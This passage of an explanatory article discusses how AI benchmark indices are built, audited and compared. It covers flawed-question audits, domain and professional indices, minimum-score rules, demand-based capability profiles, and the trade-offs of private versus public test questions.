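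Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. With results from 22 models on three benchmarks, it gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simpler methods, but it required stronger assumptions. It can also help auditors find questions that may be faulty. On GPQA Diamond, the difficulty levels that the question writers assigned had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models.

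### Auditing the components

In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews to audit benchmarks and give people what Stewart calls a consistent source of information on their quality. Readers can filter benchmarks by whether reviewers judged them verified, judged them flawed, or lacked enough information to decide. Anyone who relies on a composite can look up its component benchmarks there.

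Flawed questions affect some rankings more than others, so the label "flawed" alone doesn't show how much a ranking would change. Stanford University (2025) reports a case in which correcting flawed questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. After Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI corrected about 135 problems and dropped about 12, leaving 338.

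Reviewing every question in a benchmark takes a lot of time. *Every Benchmark Is Broken* notes that each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received an average of three hours of human review. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a way to narrow the search for flawed questions. Software looks for questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, a language model does a first review, and experts then check the most suspicious ones. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the experts checked were flawed. Experts are still necessary because a good question about an unusual skill can also produce an unusual pattern.

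### Scores by field and profession

Evaluators can publish a score for each category, as Artificial Analysis does for the four parts of its index. Readers can then see, for example, that a model is weak in science. But each category score depends on fewer tasks than the total does. The science score in that index comes from 110 tasks, so small differences between models are less reliable there.

Epoch AI's domain-specific ECI has the same problem. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a field and calculates a 90% interval partly by resampling the model's results in that field with replacement. With only two results, a quarter of the samples contain just the first and a quarter just the second. If one result implies an ECI of 150 and the other 160, the interval therefore covers at least that range. But if the two happen to agree, the interval can be narrow even though it still rests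 on only two results.

Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks for its cybersecurity score because the general ECI had almost none in that field. This improves coverage, whereas the mathematics and software engineering scores only regroup results that were already in the index. None of these scores can show which field is progressing fastest, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI.

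Artificial Analysis publishes indices for six professional fields. This table compares three of them with the main index:

| Component | Main index | Legal | Strategy and operations | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding made-up answers | 5% | 15% | 5% | – |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | 35% | – |
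| GDP.pdf | 5% | 10% | 5% | – |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 15% | – | 20% |
| Coding tests | 25% | – | – | 15% |
| Science tests | 25% | – | – | 20% |

Each professional index uses the accuracy questions relevant to its field, but otherwise consists mostly of the same tests with different weights. The legal index leaves out physics and coding, but it doesn't include a test built around legal work. Artificial Analysis runs one, Harvey LAB-AA, but reports it separately.

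New indices also give developers new targets. If the legal index uses the main index's hallucination rate, a model that declined every question would get 15 points for avoiding made-up answers, three times as many as in the main index. A developer selling to law firms would have a strong reason to train its model to be cautious, which might be what its customers want.

### Minimum scores

A profile still leaves readers to decide how much a weakness matters. If a skill is essential, an evaluator can set a minimum score for it and reject any model that scores lower, however well the model does elsewhere. A hospital might require a high score for avoiding dangerous drug combinations before it compares models on anything else.

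Some benchmarks apply a similar rule within each task. In Harvey LAB-AA, a model gets no credit for a task if its work contains a serious made-up claim. AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis, gives credit only if all five attempts at a question succeed. A hospital or law firm can learn more from such scores than from an average that combines reliable and unreliable work.

Minimum scores make measurement error more important, because a single task can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model must score at least 80% on a test with 40 tasks. A model with a long-run success rate of 85% would fail the test about 14% of the time, and one with a rate of only 75% would pass about 30% of the time. More tasks would reduce both errors. A developer may also train a model only until it barely passes, so a minimum works best when the test closely resembles the real danger.

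### Profiles based on what questions demand

The capability profiles described earlier depend on ratings of what each question demands. These ratings can also show that a benchmark measures something other than what its designers intended. The ADeLe Team compared the skills that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with the skills they measured by the team's criteria. The best match was 40%, for the science test SciBench, and nine benchmarks scored 0%. These figures depend on the team's definitions, but a mismatch is a good reason to read the questions before relying on a benchmark's label.

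The main drawback is the amount of data the method needs. An evaluator needs a model's result on every question and a rating of each question on 18 scales, while a composite needs only one total per benchmark. Some levels of demand also had very few questions, sometimes only one. The published profiles cover 15 models that are now old, and the team acknowledges that the method needs updating for today's models and agents.

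Fixed scales make it easier to compare models as new ones appear. But if developers knew that buyers relied on the 18 scales, they could train models to do well on the kinds of questions that define the scales.

### Secret tests and outside checks

Private questions are harder to leak, but they are also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can read the tasks in GDP.pdf and report a mistake, but developers can also train on them. Most FrontierMath problems are private, so few people outside Epoch AI could have noticed that more than 40% needed correction or removal.

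Evaluators can keep test questions secret and still publish other information. Epoch AI publishes logs of models' answers for some tests, but requires visitors to solve a CAPTCHA so that automated programs don't collect the logs as training data. Public scores also let outsiders recalculate an index. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* builds its own version of the ECI and compares it with Epoch AI's published values. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's AECI this way.

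Test makers can also publish the questions later. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to release GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95%. This lets outsiders check old scores once tuning toward the test no longer matters much. But the check comes too late for anyone who has already bought a model or approved its release based on those scores. For important decisions, an independent auditor could examine the private questions in advance.

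New questions avoid leaks too, but they can be hard to grade. *BYOB* describes First Proof, for which 11 mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own unpublished research. In some of the fields, only a few dozen people may be able to judge an answer. Once the problems and solutions are public, they can't serve as a fresh test.

Replacing questions regularly makes it harder to tune models to an index, but it also makes scores harder to compare over time. An evaluator can run some older models on both versions to estimate how much harder the new one is. If every model loses 10 points, the two sets of scores are easy to compare, but if one loses 6 and another loses 14, no single correction works for both. Keeping some questions in every version would allow a more direct comparison, but those questions would be the most likely to leak.
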